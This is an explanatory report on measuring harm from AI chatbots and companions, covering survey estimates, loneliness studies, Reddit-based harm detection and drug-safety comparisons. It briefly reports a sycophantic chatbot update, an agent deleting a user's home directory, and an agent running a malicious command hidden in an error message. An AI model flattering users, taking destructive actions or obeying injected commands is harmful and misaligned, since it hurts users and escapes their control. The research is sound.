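Rare events are hard to count because even a good detector produces many false alarms. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector catches 630 of them but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, or about 1,000 people. The total of 1,630 is more than twice the true number, and most of those flagged are false alarms. If the company then halves the false alarms, the total drops to about 1,130. The problem appears to have shrunk by almost a third, although just as many users show these signs.

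A company can correct for false alarms if it knows its detector's error rate very accurately, but OpenAI didn't publish an error rate with its estimates. It acknowledged the difficulty, called the figures an initial analysis and warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

The weekly figures are also hard to convert into the number of people affected over a year. The yearly share would be around 0.15 percent if the same people showed signs of attachment every week, but many times higher if different people did so each week. The figures also don't show how many people were ill before they used ChatGPT, or whether it made them worse. They can't be compared directly with the rates in Anthropic's study, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people.

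OpenAI doesn't seem to have published newer estimates. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gives a figure of more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates of attachment or psychosis. Later in 2026, OpenAI reported that its safe responses had improved by 39 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm. That figure measures how well ChatGPT replies, and it could improve while the number of people in distress rises. If the attachment rate has stayed at 0.15 percent, growth to 1.2 billion weekly users would have raised the number of people affected from 1.2 million to 1.8 million.

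Without a second estimate made in the same way, researchers can't measure a trend and test whether forum posts predict it. OpenAI also didn't break down its figures by amount of use, so researchers can't tell from them whether the people with signs of attachment were mostly heavy users.

### When the mix of users changes

That missing breakdown matters because the overall rate can rise for quite different reasons. Suppose a chatbot has a million users. One percent are heavy users, and 5 percent of them come to harm. Among the rest, the rate is 0.1 percent. That makes 500 heavy users and 990 light users harmed, or about 0.15 percent of everyone. (The match with OpenAI's attachment figure is a coincidence.)

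A companion app then closes and its users move to the chatbot, raising the share of heavy users there to 3 percent. If the risks within each group stay the same, the overall rate rises to about 0.25 percent. Nobody's individual risk has changed, because the newcomers had the same 5 percent risk on their old app.

Now suppose that no companion users arrive, but the company releases an update that makes the chatbot more flattering. The update doubles the risk for light users and does not change the risk for heavy users. The overall rate again rises to about 0.25 percent.

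| Situation | Heavy users harmed | Light users harmed | Overall rate | Heavy users' share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 990 | 0.15% | 34% |
| Heavy users rise from 1% to 3% | 1,500 | 970 | 0.25% | 61% |
| An update doubles light users' risk | 500 | 1,980 | 0.25% | 20% |

A company that tracked only the overall rate couldn't tell the two changes apart, even though they call for different responses. Help aimed at the heaviest users would reach most of the people harmed after the companion users arrived, but only a fifth of those harmed after the update, which the company would do better to withdraw. A forum of heavy users would also be misleading, because it would grow when the companion users arrived, though nobody had become worse off, and might show no change when the update doubled the risk for everyone else.

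Dividing the records by amount of use would separate these two cases, but not a third in which light users gradually become heavy ones. If their risk rises from 0.1 to 5 percent as their use increases, the totals are the same as when the companion users arrived, but here using the chatbot more has harmed people. Researchers could tell the difference only by following the same people over time.

The overall rate of harm from ChatGPT could rise or fall without any change in the product, because its mix of users is changing. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reported in September 2025 that adoption had spread well beyond the early users, which would tend to lower the share of heavy users. But OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that people use it more often and for more kinds of task over time, which would tend to raise that share.

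Evidence also suggests that changing the product can affect ordinary users. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people, chosen to represent the American population, to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

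By the end, people who used the flattering version were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with others. The effect is small and came from a few conversations a week.

In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 55 percent wanted to continue with the flattering one. A company that follows its users' preferences could therefore make its chatbot flattering for everyone at once, including people who use it too little to have a reason to join a forum about it.

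## What population surveys show

Surveys can reach people who use a chatbot too little to join a forum about it. By sampling the whole population, researchers can estimate how many adults turn to AI for comfort or company. Surveys of companion users alone can't provide that estimate, but they let researchers compare users, for example by checking whether those with fewer friends talk to their companion more.

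### Emotional support among adults

The highest of the main estimates comes from AISI, which reported in December 2025 that 33 percent of 2,028 British adults had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. The report doesn't give the exact question. The category covered companionship, emotional support and social interaction, so it could include both someone who talks to an AI companion every night and someone who once told ChatGPT about a bad day at work. Most of these people used AI this way less than once a week.

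The lowest estimate comes from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults between 17 and 23 February. In Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), which breaks the answers down by purpose, 10 percent said they ever used chatbots "for emotional support or advice" and 4 percent "for companionship". The 14 percent that JCOTS attributes to Pew seems to be the sum of these figures. Anyone who used chatbots for both purposes would be counted twice, so the share who used them for either purpose is between 10 and 14 percent.

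*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults for the Oxford Internet Institute. The survey asked about using chatbots for personal and emotional support, such as "talking through relationship problems, or asking for help with important decisions". Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, 12 percent did this very often, 19 percent occasionally and 24 percent very rarely. The report's headline figure of 31 percent combines the first two answers, and including "very rarely" would raise it to 55 percent.

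The Oxford survey's 31 percent is a share of weekly chatbot users, so it is not directly comparable to AISI's 33 percent. About 68 percent of the Oxford sample used chatbots weekly. If 55 percent of those users had ever sought support, they make up about 37 percent of the whole sample, before counting less frequent users. The two British surveys therefore agree fairly well when this 37 percent, rather than the 31 percent, is compared with AISI's figure.

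Both figures may be too high. Enock and Margetts recruited people through Prolific and matched them to the population by age, gender and region, but not by interest in technology. Almost 93 percent of their sample had used a chatbot, compared with 58 percent in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. Ipsos also found that only 35 percent used one weekly. If 31 percent of those weekly users seek support at least occasionally, they make up about 11 percent of British adults, which is close to Pew's figure for Americans. AISI's participants also took part in Kirk and colleagues' month-long chatbot trial, so they may also include few people who avoid AI.

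Some surveys cover only AI users. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with their mental health. Since about half of American adults use chatbots, Pew's 10 percent equals roughly 20 percent of users. The rest of the gap may come from the broader wording or from differences between the samples. In the study Gawel describes, almost half of users in severe psychological distress had sought this kind of help from AI, so people who seek it are more troubled than other users to begin with.

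### What counts as an AI companion

Estimates of companion use vary even more. In AISI's survey, 5 percent used chatbots designed as friends or romantic partners, according to the news site GMX. AISI reported product use only for respondents who made some emotional use of AI. If the 5 percent is a share of that group, less than 2 percent of the whole sample used such chatbots.

Enock and Margetts asked chatbot users whether they had ever used an AI companion, such as a character on Replika or Character.AI, and 20.2 percent of the whole sample had. Almost a third of these companion users had done so only once or twice, and 7.6 percent used one daily, which is about 1.5 percent of everyone surveyed.

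*Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025) put the figure at 79 percent. The survey, done for the Autonomy Institute, a British research group, covered about 1,150 people aged 18 to 24, also recruited through Prolific. Young people use companions more, but age alone is unlikely to explain a figure four times as high. Half of the respondents said they used companions for life advice and only 10 percent for friendship, so many were probably counting ChatGPT or similar assistants as companions.

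The answer options in a survey can also mislead. Muldoon and Mullally conclude that over half of their respondents used companions for 30 minutes or more each day. But the shortest option after "not at all" was 30 minutes, so someone who chatted for five minutes had no accurate option. In the same survey, only 15 percent said they used a companion daily.

Estimates of how many users treat a chatbot as a companion can vary widely with the measure used, even within a single group of people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. When asked to choose one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8 percent chose companionship. When they described their favourite chatbot in their own words, 51 percent used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the 237 who donated their chats, 92.9 percent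 had at least one conversation that software classified as companionship.

| Survey | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 2,028 British adults | Emotional use in the past year | 33% |
| Enock and Margetts | 2,002 British adults | Ever used an AI companion | 20% |
| Enock and Margetts | Weekly chatbot users in that sample | Personal and emotional support, at least occasionally | 31% |
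| Pew Research Center | 5,119 American adults | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | The same adults | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Muldoon and Mullally | About 1,150 British people aged 18 to 24 | Ever used an AI companion | 79% |

### Age, gender and romance

Young adults are more likely than other adults to seek emotional support from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the share of adults under 30 who do so at twice the average for all adults. In the Oxford survey, weekly users' odds of seeking such support were 26 percent lower with each additional decade of age.

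Teenagers appear less likely than people in their twenties to use AI for conversation or emotional support. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports on another Pew survey, in which 16 percent of American teenagers used AI for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. The adults answered a separate survey, so some of the difference may come from timing. Still, nothing in these figures suggests that the teenagers who post about Character.AI are typical of their age group.

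The Oxford survey also found that men had 51 percent higher odds than other users of roleplaying with a chatbot, but about 32 percent lower odds of asking one for personal support. Qian and colleagues' web-traffic data similarly showed that men accounted for most use of companion platforms. Anyone using roleplay forums as a warning may therefore hear from relatively few of the women who talk through their problems with a general chatbot.

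Romance is much less common than emotional support. In Muldoon and Mullally's survey of young adults, 9 percent had ever used a companion for "an intimate, romantic or sexual conversation", and only 4 percent gave such conversations as a reason for using one. The American survey that Chang and colleagues cite found up to 19 percent, but its wording could cover more than conversation. According to Replika, around 60 percent of its paying users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. A forum of those subscribers would greatly overstate how common AI romance is among young people.

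### Differences between companion users

Zhang and colleagues released their study as a preprint in June 2025 and published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. They measured wellbeing with six questions, on life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, social support and belonging. They also asked how willing people were to tell chatbots personal things and how many friends and relatives they could talk to about private matters.

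People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than those who used them mainly for other purposes. More intense users had higher wellbeing on average, but five of the seven questions used to score intensity measured emotional connection to chatbots and how far chatbots had become part of a person's routine, so someone could score highly without spending long hours on them.

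Zhang and colleagues report that the link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among intense users. Their model implies that the gap widened because wellbeing rose among people with other main purposes, by 0.30 points for each standard deviation of intensity, while it hardly changed among companionship users (0.30 minus 0.31).

The pattern for disclosure was more worrying. Among companionship users, wellbeing was about 0.30 points lower for each standard deviation increase in willingness to tell chatbots personal things. But only about 130 people met this definition of companionship users, and neither pattern appeared when the team identified them from their own descriptions instead.

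People with fewer confidants were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship and were more willing to disclose personal things. This only weakly supports the suspicion that lonely people choose companion apps, because number of confidants, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained about 3 percent of the variation in who used chatbots mainly for companionship. Using chatbots this way also did not seem to make up for a lack of confidants.

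Diyi Yang, who led the research, said in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The study surveyed people only once, so it can't show that using AI made them lonelier. Unhappy people may instead seek companionship from AI and confide in it more, a possibility acknowledged in the paper.

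Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 people who had used a companion chatbot at least weekly for a month or more. Longer sessions did not significantly predict loneliness once the team accounted for personality, social networks and problematic use. Neuroticism and a small social network were the strongest predictors. Problematic use was more common among people with longer sessions, so accounting for it could hide part of any effect of session length. A separate test found an indirect effect through problematic use, but it was very small.

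The team then sorted users into seven profiles. Users in two of these had similarly high levels of problematic use but very different social lives. "Fulfilled Dependent Users" (18 percent) had long sessions, below-average loneliness and adequate support from other people. "Lonely Moderate Users" (14 percent) had little social contact and often preferred chatbots to people. A forum post about being unable to stop could come from someone in either group.

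These seven profiles overlap, however. A silhouette score measures how much closer people are to their own profile than to the nearest other one, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average here was −0.04, so the typical person fitted a neighbouring profile about as well as their own. The profiles usefully describe different combinations of traits, but they don't show that there are seven kinds of user.

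Both studies also left out people who tried a companion briefly and stopped. Zhang and colleagues required participants to have used Character.AI for more than a month and talked with at least three chatbots. Their sample, like forums, is therefore of little use for estimating how many of the people who try a companion go on to have problems.

### Loneliness over a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly gives a better idea of whether loneliness comes before or after chatbot use. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, did this over 12 months in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 adults answered at least one of four surveys and 979 answered them all. Each survey asked how often, in the previous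 four months, people had used chatbots for social purposes such as conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions.

People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots socially more often by the next. People whose social use had increased also tended to feel more isolated four months later. This suggests a loop in which lonely people turn to chatbots and then become lonelier.

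The second half of the loop, in which chatbot use predicts later isolation, is less certain. Folk and Dunn found it when they measured isolation with a single question, but not when they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection. People who felt less connected on the broader measure later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Perhaps chatbots affect passing feelings of isolation more than they affect friendships. A bad week can also easily change how someone answers a single question.

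Even a clear order of events can't establish cause. Suppose a woman slowly falls out with her friends. In spring she starts asking a chatbot for advice about them, and by autumn she feels isolated. Her chatbot use came before the isolation, but the falling-out could explain both. The researchers asked about major events such as breakups and moving house, but a gradual change like this one is easy to miss. They call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Dunn sounded more confident about the first half of the loop in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, saying that people seem "more inclined to turn to AI for companionship" as they become lonelier.

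Fortune (2026) describes a 28-day experiment in which researchers asked half of 12,365 French adults to have personal conversations with chatbots. Loneliness rose in that group, even though people enjoyed the conversations. This is some evidence that chatbot use can increase loneliness, but the participants were following instructions, and people who seek out a chatbot when lonely may react differently.

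### Why use can't stand in for dependence

The share of Americans who told Pew they use chatbots rose from 33 to 49 percent in two years, according to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026). Folk and Dunn repeatedly surveyed people about social use, which is closer to companionship, and found no similar growth. Between 26 and 30 percent of their participants used chatbots socially in each survey, and the average frequency didn't change significantly over the year.

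Neither trend shows whether more people are finding chatbots hard to give up. If 10 percent of adults use chatbots for support and one in 20 of them can't cut down, 0.5 percent of adults are dependent. If use then doubles to 20 percent, but the new users are more casual and only one in 40 of all support users can't cut down, the dependent share of adults is still 0.5 percent. If use instead stays at 10 percent while the risk rises to one in ten, dependence doubles to 1 percent, but a survey of use would find no change.

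Muldoon and Mullally asked young adults whether they sometimes felt dependent on an AI companion and used it more than they wanted to, and 17 percent said yes. The question combines two experiences, and the word "sometimes" means that people who felt this way only occasionally could answer yes. It also doesn't cover whether the companion had displaced sleep, work or friends. Only about 8 percent of the sample spent an hour or more a day with a companion, so at least half of those who answered yes spent less than that. Many of them may have felt only mild regret about how much they used it.

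The survey was also taken only once, in 2025, when Character.AI users were already describing compulsive use in public, so it doesn't show whether the 17 percent share was rising, steady or falling. If the share had been 2 percent in 2023, the problem may have appeared on the forums before it became common among ordinary young people. If it had been 17 percent all along, the forums only made an existing problem visible.

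To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to ask comparable samples the same questions about dependence at least twice, and preferably several times. They could ask whether people had tried to cut down and failed, and separately whether chatbot use had taken time away from sleep, work or other people. Enock and Margetts have published their full questionnaire and data, so another team could repeat their survey with these questions added. It would also help to recruit people at random instead of from a panel where nearly everyone already uses AI.

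Strict survey questions about dependence need large samples because few people meet their criteria. If 0.5 percent of adults are dependent, a survey of 2,000 will find about ten of them. If the true rate doubles, another survey of that size will find about 20, but chance alone could plausibly produce that difference. A survey as large as Pew's would find about 26 people and then 51, an increase much harder to attribute to chance.

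## From forum posts to the wider population

Forums offer far more accounts of dependence than a survey can. Rowe and colleagues found about 19,100 Reddit posts about AI addiction, dependence and over-reliance in 18 months, but nobody knows how many users had these problems without posting.

### The Google and Edinburgh study

Rowe and colleagues, at Google and the University of Edinburgh, used a language model to filter 5.7 million posts down to about 575,000 on harm from AI. The model summarised these posts, listed the problems in each and merged similar ones. It then sorted the most common problems into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, and assigned each post to one or more of them. The computation cost about $3,500, far less than a large survey would.

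The team didn't give the model an expert list of risks to start from, but the result covered, at least partly, 21 of the 24 risks in an MIT taxonomy. It also included grief over lost companions, which had no direct equivalent in any expert list the team reviewed. This is good evidence that forums can reveal kinds of harm experts have overlooked.

To test the filter, two researchers checked 50 posts that the model had kept and 50 that it had rejected. Of the kept posts, 70 percent described an AI harm (a precision of 0.70). The model had kept all but one of the harm posts in the sample (a recall of 0.97).

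Recall was probably lower across the whole collection, where the model rejected about nine posts for every one it kept. If one in 50 of the rejected posts described a harm, the model missed about 100,000 such posts and correctly kept about 400,000, which gives a recall of roughly 0.80. This estimate depends on a single missed post, so it is very uncertain.

The way the team chose forums is a bigger problem for measuring trends. The team ran the filter on posts from May and June 2026, picked the 1,000 forums with the highest share of harm posts, and then collected those forums' posts back to January 2025. This could easily have left out a forum that was full of complaints in 2025 but quiet by the following summer. Harm posts are therefore more likely to appear to rise over the period, even if they didn't rise on Reddit as a whole.

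That bias can't easily explain the sudden peaks in companion grief, which match known events. The largest came with OpenAI's two withdrawals of GPT-4o. Smaller ones followed Character.AI's age restrictions in October 2025 and its removal of older chat models in April and May 2026. More than half of the grief posts came from r/CharacterAI, r/ChatGPT and r/ChatGPTcomplaints.

In one of the posts behind the steep rise in complaints about agents, a user returned to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. In another, an agent ran a malicious command hidden in an error message, which gave a hacker access to the user's computer. Enthusiasts had these agents before most workers did, so they may well have met such failures first. But forum members did not experience the withdrawal of GPT-4o any earlier than other users did.

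The grief posts appeared within days of each product change, but the team ran its models in August 2026 and built its categories from all 18 months of posts. Someone watching Reddit in August 2025 would have had to recognise the pattern without the later posts.

The team left it to future research to determine whether users' worries predict later harm. Its three detailed case studies of trends cover agents, AI at work and companion grief, but not dependence.

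### How willingness to post can create a false trend

Suppose a share *r* of a chatbot's users is harmed. Harmed users post on its forum with probability *a*, and unharmed users with probability *b*. The harmed share of posters is then:

*ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*)

For example, suppose 0.15 percent of users are harmed (*r*), 5 percent of harmed users post (*a*), and 0.05 percent of other users post (*b*). Of a million users, 1,500 are harmed, and 75 of them post. About 499 of the other 998,500 also post. Harmed users therefore make up about 13 percent of posters, almost 90 times their share of all users.

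Suppose a newspaper article prompts more harmed users to post, so that *a* doubles to 10 percent. The harmed share of posters then rises to about 23 percent, even though the number of harmed users hasn't changed.

| Situation | *r* | *a* | *b* | Harmed share of posters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.15% | 5% | 0.05% | 13% |
| Harmed users become twice as likely to post | 0.15% | 10% | 0.05% | 23% |
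| Unharmed users become half as likely to post | 0.15% | 5% | 0.025% | 23% |
| Harm doubles | 0.30% | 5% | 0.05% | 23% |
| Harm doubles, but harmed users become half as likely to post | 0.30% | 2.5% | 0.05% | 13% |

A change in who posts looks exactly like a real doubling of harm, and it can also hide one completely. Counting harmed posters instead of calculating their share doesn't solve the problem, because the count doubles from 75 to 150 whether harm doubles or harmed users become twice as willing to post.

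The formula can also be used to estimate *r* from the share of posters who are harmed, but this requires knowing the ratio of *a* to *b*, which can't be determined from forum posts alone. If 13 percent of posters are harmed, the share of all users harmed is about 1.5 percent when harmed users are ten times as likely to post as others, but only 0.015 percent when they are 1,000 times as likely.

Forum trends could still be useful if *a* and *b* stayed constant, because a rise in the forum's figure would then mean a rise in harm.

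### Why posting habits change

Press attention can raise or lower a forum's figures. An article may show harmed users where to find others like them, which raises *a*. It may also bring trolls who drive members into private groups, as happened to some people with AI partners, which lowers *a*. Technical faults can change the figures even faster. Posting on r/CharacterAI rose more than thirtyfold during an outage, although users' dependence could not have grown that much in an hour.

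Members also learn words from one another. A student who complained in 2024 of wasting evenings on a roleplay app might write in 2026 about "addiction" and "relapse" because other members do. A researcher counting those words would see a rise even if the student's use of the app hadn't changed. Using a language model to classify posts by meaning is less prone to this error than a keyword search, but it still depends on how people describe themselves.

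Moderators can make complaints disappear from the data without deleting them. Suppose a companion app changes its model and moderators direct all complaints to a single thread, so hundreds of complaints become comments under one post. Rowe and colleagues excluded comments because their data included only some of them, so their count could fall just as complaints peaked.

Researchers who rely on forums also lose track of people who quit, as happens on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI when relationships end. Other users never post, or they post in distress at night and delete the post in the morning.

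The number of posts can also differ greatly from the number of people posting. Suppose the 75 harmed posters in the example write ten posts each, about the average in the campaign to save GPT-4o, and the other 499 write one each. Harmed users are still 13 percent of posters, but they write 60 percent of the posts. Chatbots widen this gap because a user with an "awakened" persona can publish a long manifesto every day with almost no effort. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that platforms increasingly contain AI-written posts, but they filtered for descriptions of harm, not for human authors.

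Researchers can sometimes correct for Reddit's young, male and American lean by giving more weight to posts from underrepresented groups. That requires knowing posters' ages and genders, which Reddit doesn't display. Even then, a 60-year-old woman who posts on r/CharacterAI probably isn't typical of women her age, so giving her posts extra weight could make the estimate worse.

### Comparing Replika users with similar Reddit users

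Researchers can remove some of these differences by comparing companion users with similar people who also post on Reddit. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* with people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" on r/replika. They collected each person's Reddit history from the year before and the year after their first post or comment on a Replika forum.

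The team used two comparison groups, one from forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant and the other from general forums about films and cute animals. It calculated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, based on how often they posted, the words they used and earlier signs of distress in their writing. It then compared people with similar scores. This left 1,984 Replika users, 5,657 people from the voice assistant forums and 6,770 from the general ones.

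Finally, the team compared how each group's writing changed from the first year to the second. Software classified posts as expressing loneliness or suicidal thoughts if they resembled posts from forums on those subjects.

| Kind of language | Replika users compared with voice assistant users | Replika users compared with general Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 106% higher | 63% higher |
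| Suicidal thoughts | 28% higher | 38% higher |

The differences were small, between 0.12 and 0.19 standard deviations, even though these percentages sound alarming. Encouragingly, Replika users' writing also focused more on other people, and signs of anxiety fell relative to the voice assistant group.

Matching can remove differences that the researchers measured, such as how much people posted or how lonely they already sounded. Comparing changes over time also removes fixed differences that nobody measured, such as a lifelong tendency to write gloomily. But neither method can remove the effect of something that changes at the same time as Replika use, such as a divorce that leaves someone lonely and sends them to r/replika.

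Matching may even have created part of the loneliness result. Replika users' loneliness score barely changed (0.03), while the comparison groups' scores fell by 0.47 and 0.30. To match a lonely Replika user, a film fan must have written unusually lonely posts during the first year. Some of these film fans had probably just had a bad year and would have sounded less lonely the next year anyway. If Replika users' loneliness was more persistent, a gap would have opened even without any effect from the app. Yuan and colleagues report that the groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

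The starting date is also a problem. The team used each person's first post on a Replika forum, but some people might have been using the app for years by then. Some may have joined the forum because Luka changed their companion in February 2023. Their later sadness could then be due more to the loss of that companion than to having used the app.

The team's interviews with 15 companion users suggest that the effects vary. One person used a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation with a friend. Another no longer saw the need for friends and said, "Replika is enough for me."

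The study's comparison groups make it stronger evidence than a count of unhappy posts. But everyone in it posted on Reddit, so the matching made Replika users more comparable to other Reddit users, not to the general population.

### Side effects of medicines

Medical researchers have been testing social media as an early warning system for longer, and they have official records to compare it with. Another source is useful because clinical trials are too small to detect very rare side effects, as *The Use of Social Media in Detecting Drug Safety–Related New Black Box* explains, and official reports are incomplete. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* cites an estimate that between 78 and 99 percent of side effects in France went unreported from 1997 to 2002.

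In one of the broadest tests, the WEB-RADR project collected more than 6 million Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs (Caster, Dietrich and colleagues, 2018, *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*). The researchers looked for side effects that people mentioned with a particular drug more often than expected, then checked the results against two lists of known problems, one of 200 confirmed safety signals and one of 62 changes to American drug labels.

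The method did no better than chance, scoring between 0.47 and 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. VigiBase, a database of official side-effect reports, scored between 0.55 and 0.69.

| List of known problems | Detected early on Twitter and Facebook, at best | Detected early in VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| 200 confirmed safety signals | 31 (16%) | 66 (33%) |
| 62 changes to drug labels | 4 (6%) | 17 (27%) |

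Most of these problems showed up only later even in the official reports, so social media fell short of a fairly low standard. Caster and colleagues concluded that broad searches of Twitter and Facebook shouldn't take resources away from other safety work.

*The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies, argues that this conclusion is weak because the project mostly identified side effects by matching strings of text. This criticism is serious because such software could easily miss someone who writes that a pill "made my legs feel like concrete". Modern language models would probably do better, but they would still miss side effects that patients never posted about.

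Forums for patients have had more mixed results. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared reviews of two drugs on the website AskaPatient with reports to the American drug regulator, the FDA. The drugs were atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug generally considered safe, and sibutramine, a weight-loss drug that the FDA withdrew in 2010 because of heart attacks and strokes.

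The team used a Granger causality test, which despite its name tests prediction, not cause. It asks whether one series of figures improves a forecast of another:

*y*ₜ = *c* + Σ*α*ᵢ*y*ₜ₋ᵢ + Σ*β*ᵢ*x*ₜ₋ᵢ + *u*ₜ

Here, *y*ₜ is the number of FDA reports in a given month, *y*ₜ₋ᵢ is the number *i* months earlier, and *x*ₜ₋ᵢ is the number of reviews *i* months earlier. The constant *c* is a baseline, and *u*ₜ is the forecast error. If all the *β* values are zero, the reviews add nothing to a forecast based on past FDA reports.

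Reviews of sibutramine that mentioned heart problems helped predict FDA reports of them 11 months later. Reviews of atorvastatin didn't help predict FDA reports, even though there were almost four times as many of them. The sibutramine result is fragile because only 38 reviews in more than 11 years mentioned heart problems. Predicting FDA reports also isn't quite the same as predicting how many patients were harmed.

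The reviewers' ratings were a poor guide to which drug was safer. Sibutramine averaged 4.0 out of 5 and atorvastatin 2.1. People taking sibutramine could see their weight loss but not their risk of a stroke. Happy posts about AI companions may be similarly poor evidence of safety if the harm develops slowly or is hard for the user to notice.

Reviewers were also seven to ten years younger on average than the people in the FDA reports, and they described far fewer serious problems. But *Descriptions of Adverse Drug Reactions Are Less Informative in Forums* found that French forum posts, though less detailed than official reports, contained more unexpected reactions.

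### New recreational drugs

Forums have a better record of spotting new recreational drugs. *Online drug user-led harm reduction in Hungary* describes Daath, a forum whose members reported that "Spice" smoking mixes had cannabis-like effects long before laboratories found synthetic cannabinoids in them. Members also discussed the party drug BZP before the authorities seized any in Hungary, and warned of cannabis laced with ground quartz before the media reported it.

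Forums like these can cover new drugs thoroughly. *Identifying New/Emerging Psychoactive Substances at the Time of COVID-19* found Reddit threads on 16 of 18 new substances, but only seven appeared on Twitter. In the United States, the National Drug Early Warning System now monitors about 80 Reddit communities. It recorded a rise in mentions of nitazenes, a group of powerful opioids, between 2023 and 2024. *Insights About Nitazene Use From Self-reported Experiences on Reddit* cites earlier research in which Reddit posts predicted trends in toxicology results.

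Daath's successes are weaker evidence of its reliability because the account omits how many of its warnings were wrong, and a forum that warns about everything will sometimes be first. *The search for the “next” euphoric non-fentanil novel synthetic opioids* points out that posters can also be mistaken about what they took or have hidden reasons for posting. Chatbot users usually know which product they are using but may not know which model answered them, because a company can switch models during a conversation.

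The drug forums had an easier task than WEB-RADR. Their members only had to notice that a new drug existed, and they were using it before any laboratory had tested it. WEB-RADR had to decide which drug, if any, had caused each of thousands of ordinary complaints. An AI forum is therefore more likely to provide the first reports of a new kind of harm, such as an agent deleting files, than to predict how many people will have trouble sleeping.

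### A test for AI forums

In a sound test, researchers would name the pattern they are looking for before they look at the data. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that researchers must specify a harmful outcome, because a change in a user may be good for them. "More attachment to AI" would be too vague. A better choice would be trying and failing to cut down on chatbots in the past three months, and also losing sleep, work or time with others because of chatbot use.

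The forum measure should stay the same throughout the study. Researchers would choose forums by their subject, not by how many complaints they contained, and keep the list fixed. Each month, they would count each poster once and divide the number who described the pattern by the total number of posters. They would include comments and decide in advance how to handle outages. The safest way to label the posts would be with an open model kept on the team's own computers, since a company could withdraw a commercial one partway through. People would still need to check a fresh sample every few months in case new slang caused the model to mislabel posts.

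For the population measure, researchers would put the same questions to a new random sample of adults every three months. They should also record how much people use chatbots, because the overall rate can change when the mix of users changes. Asking whether respondents had posted about chatbots on a public forum would give rough estimates of *a* and *b* and show whether these were changing.

Even a survey of 5,000 adults could barely distinguish a forecast of 1.0 percent from one of 1.3 percent, because its margin of error at those rates is about 0.3 percentage points. A survey of 20,000 would halve the margin.

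Researchers also have to fix the lead time in advance, because trying every delay from one to 12 months gives them many chances to find a match by accident. They might predict that forum posts up to June will improve the forecast for December. To test this, they would make one forecast from past surveys alone and another from past surveys and forum posts, then see which was closer to the actual December figure. A six-month lead time might be too long for agents, given how quickly their use has spread.

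Three years of quarterly surveys would provide only 12 results for each pattern. Researchers could get more evidence by testing several patterns in several countries, including some patterns they don't expect to spread. Suppose they follow 40 combinations of pattern and country, and predict from forum posts that 20 of them will become more common among ordinary users. If eight of those 20 do, but so do seven of the other 20, the predictions were hardly better than guessing.

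A forum could pass this test even if nobody knew why its members had problems first. A health service could use a successful forecast to plan for more patients, but a company deciding whether to make its chatbot less affectionate would still need a controlled trial.
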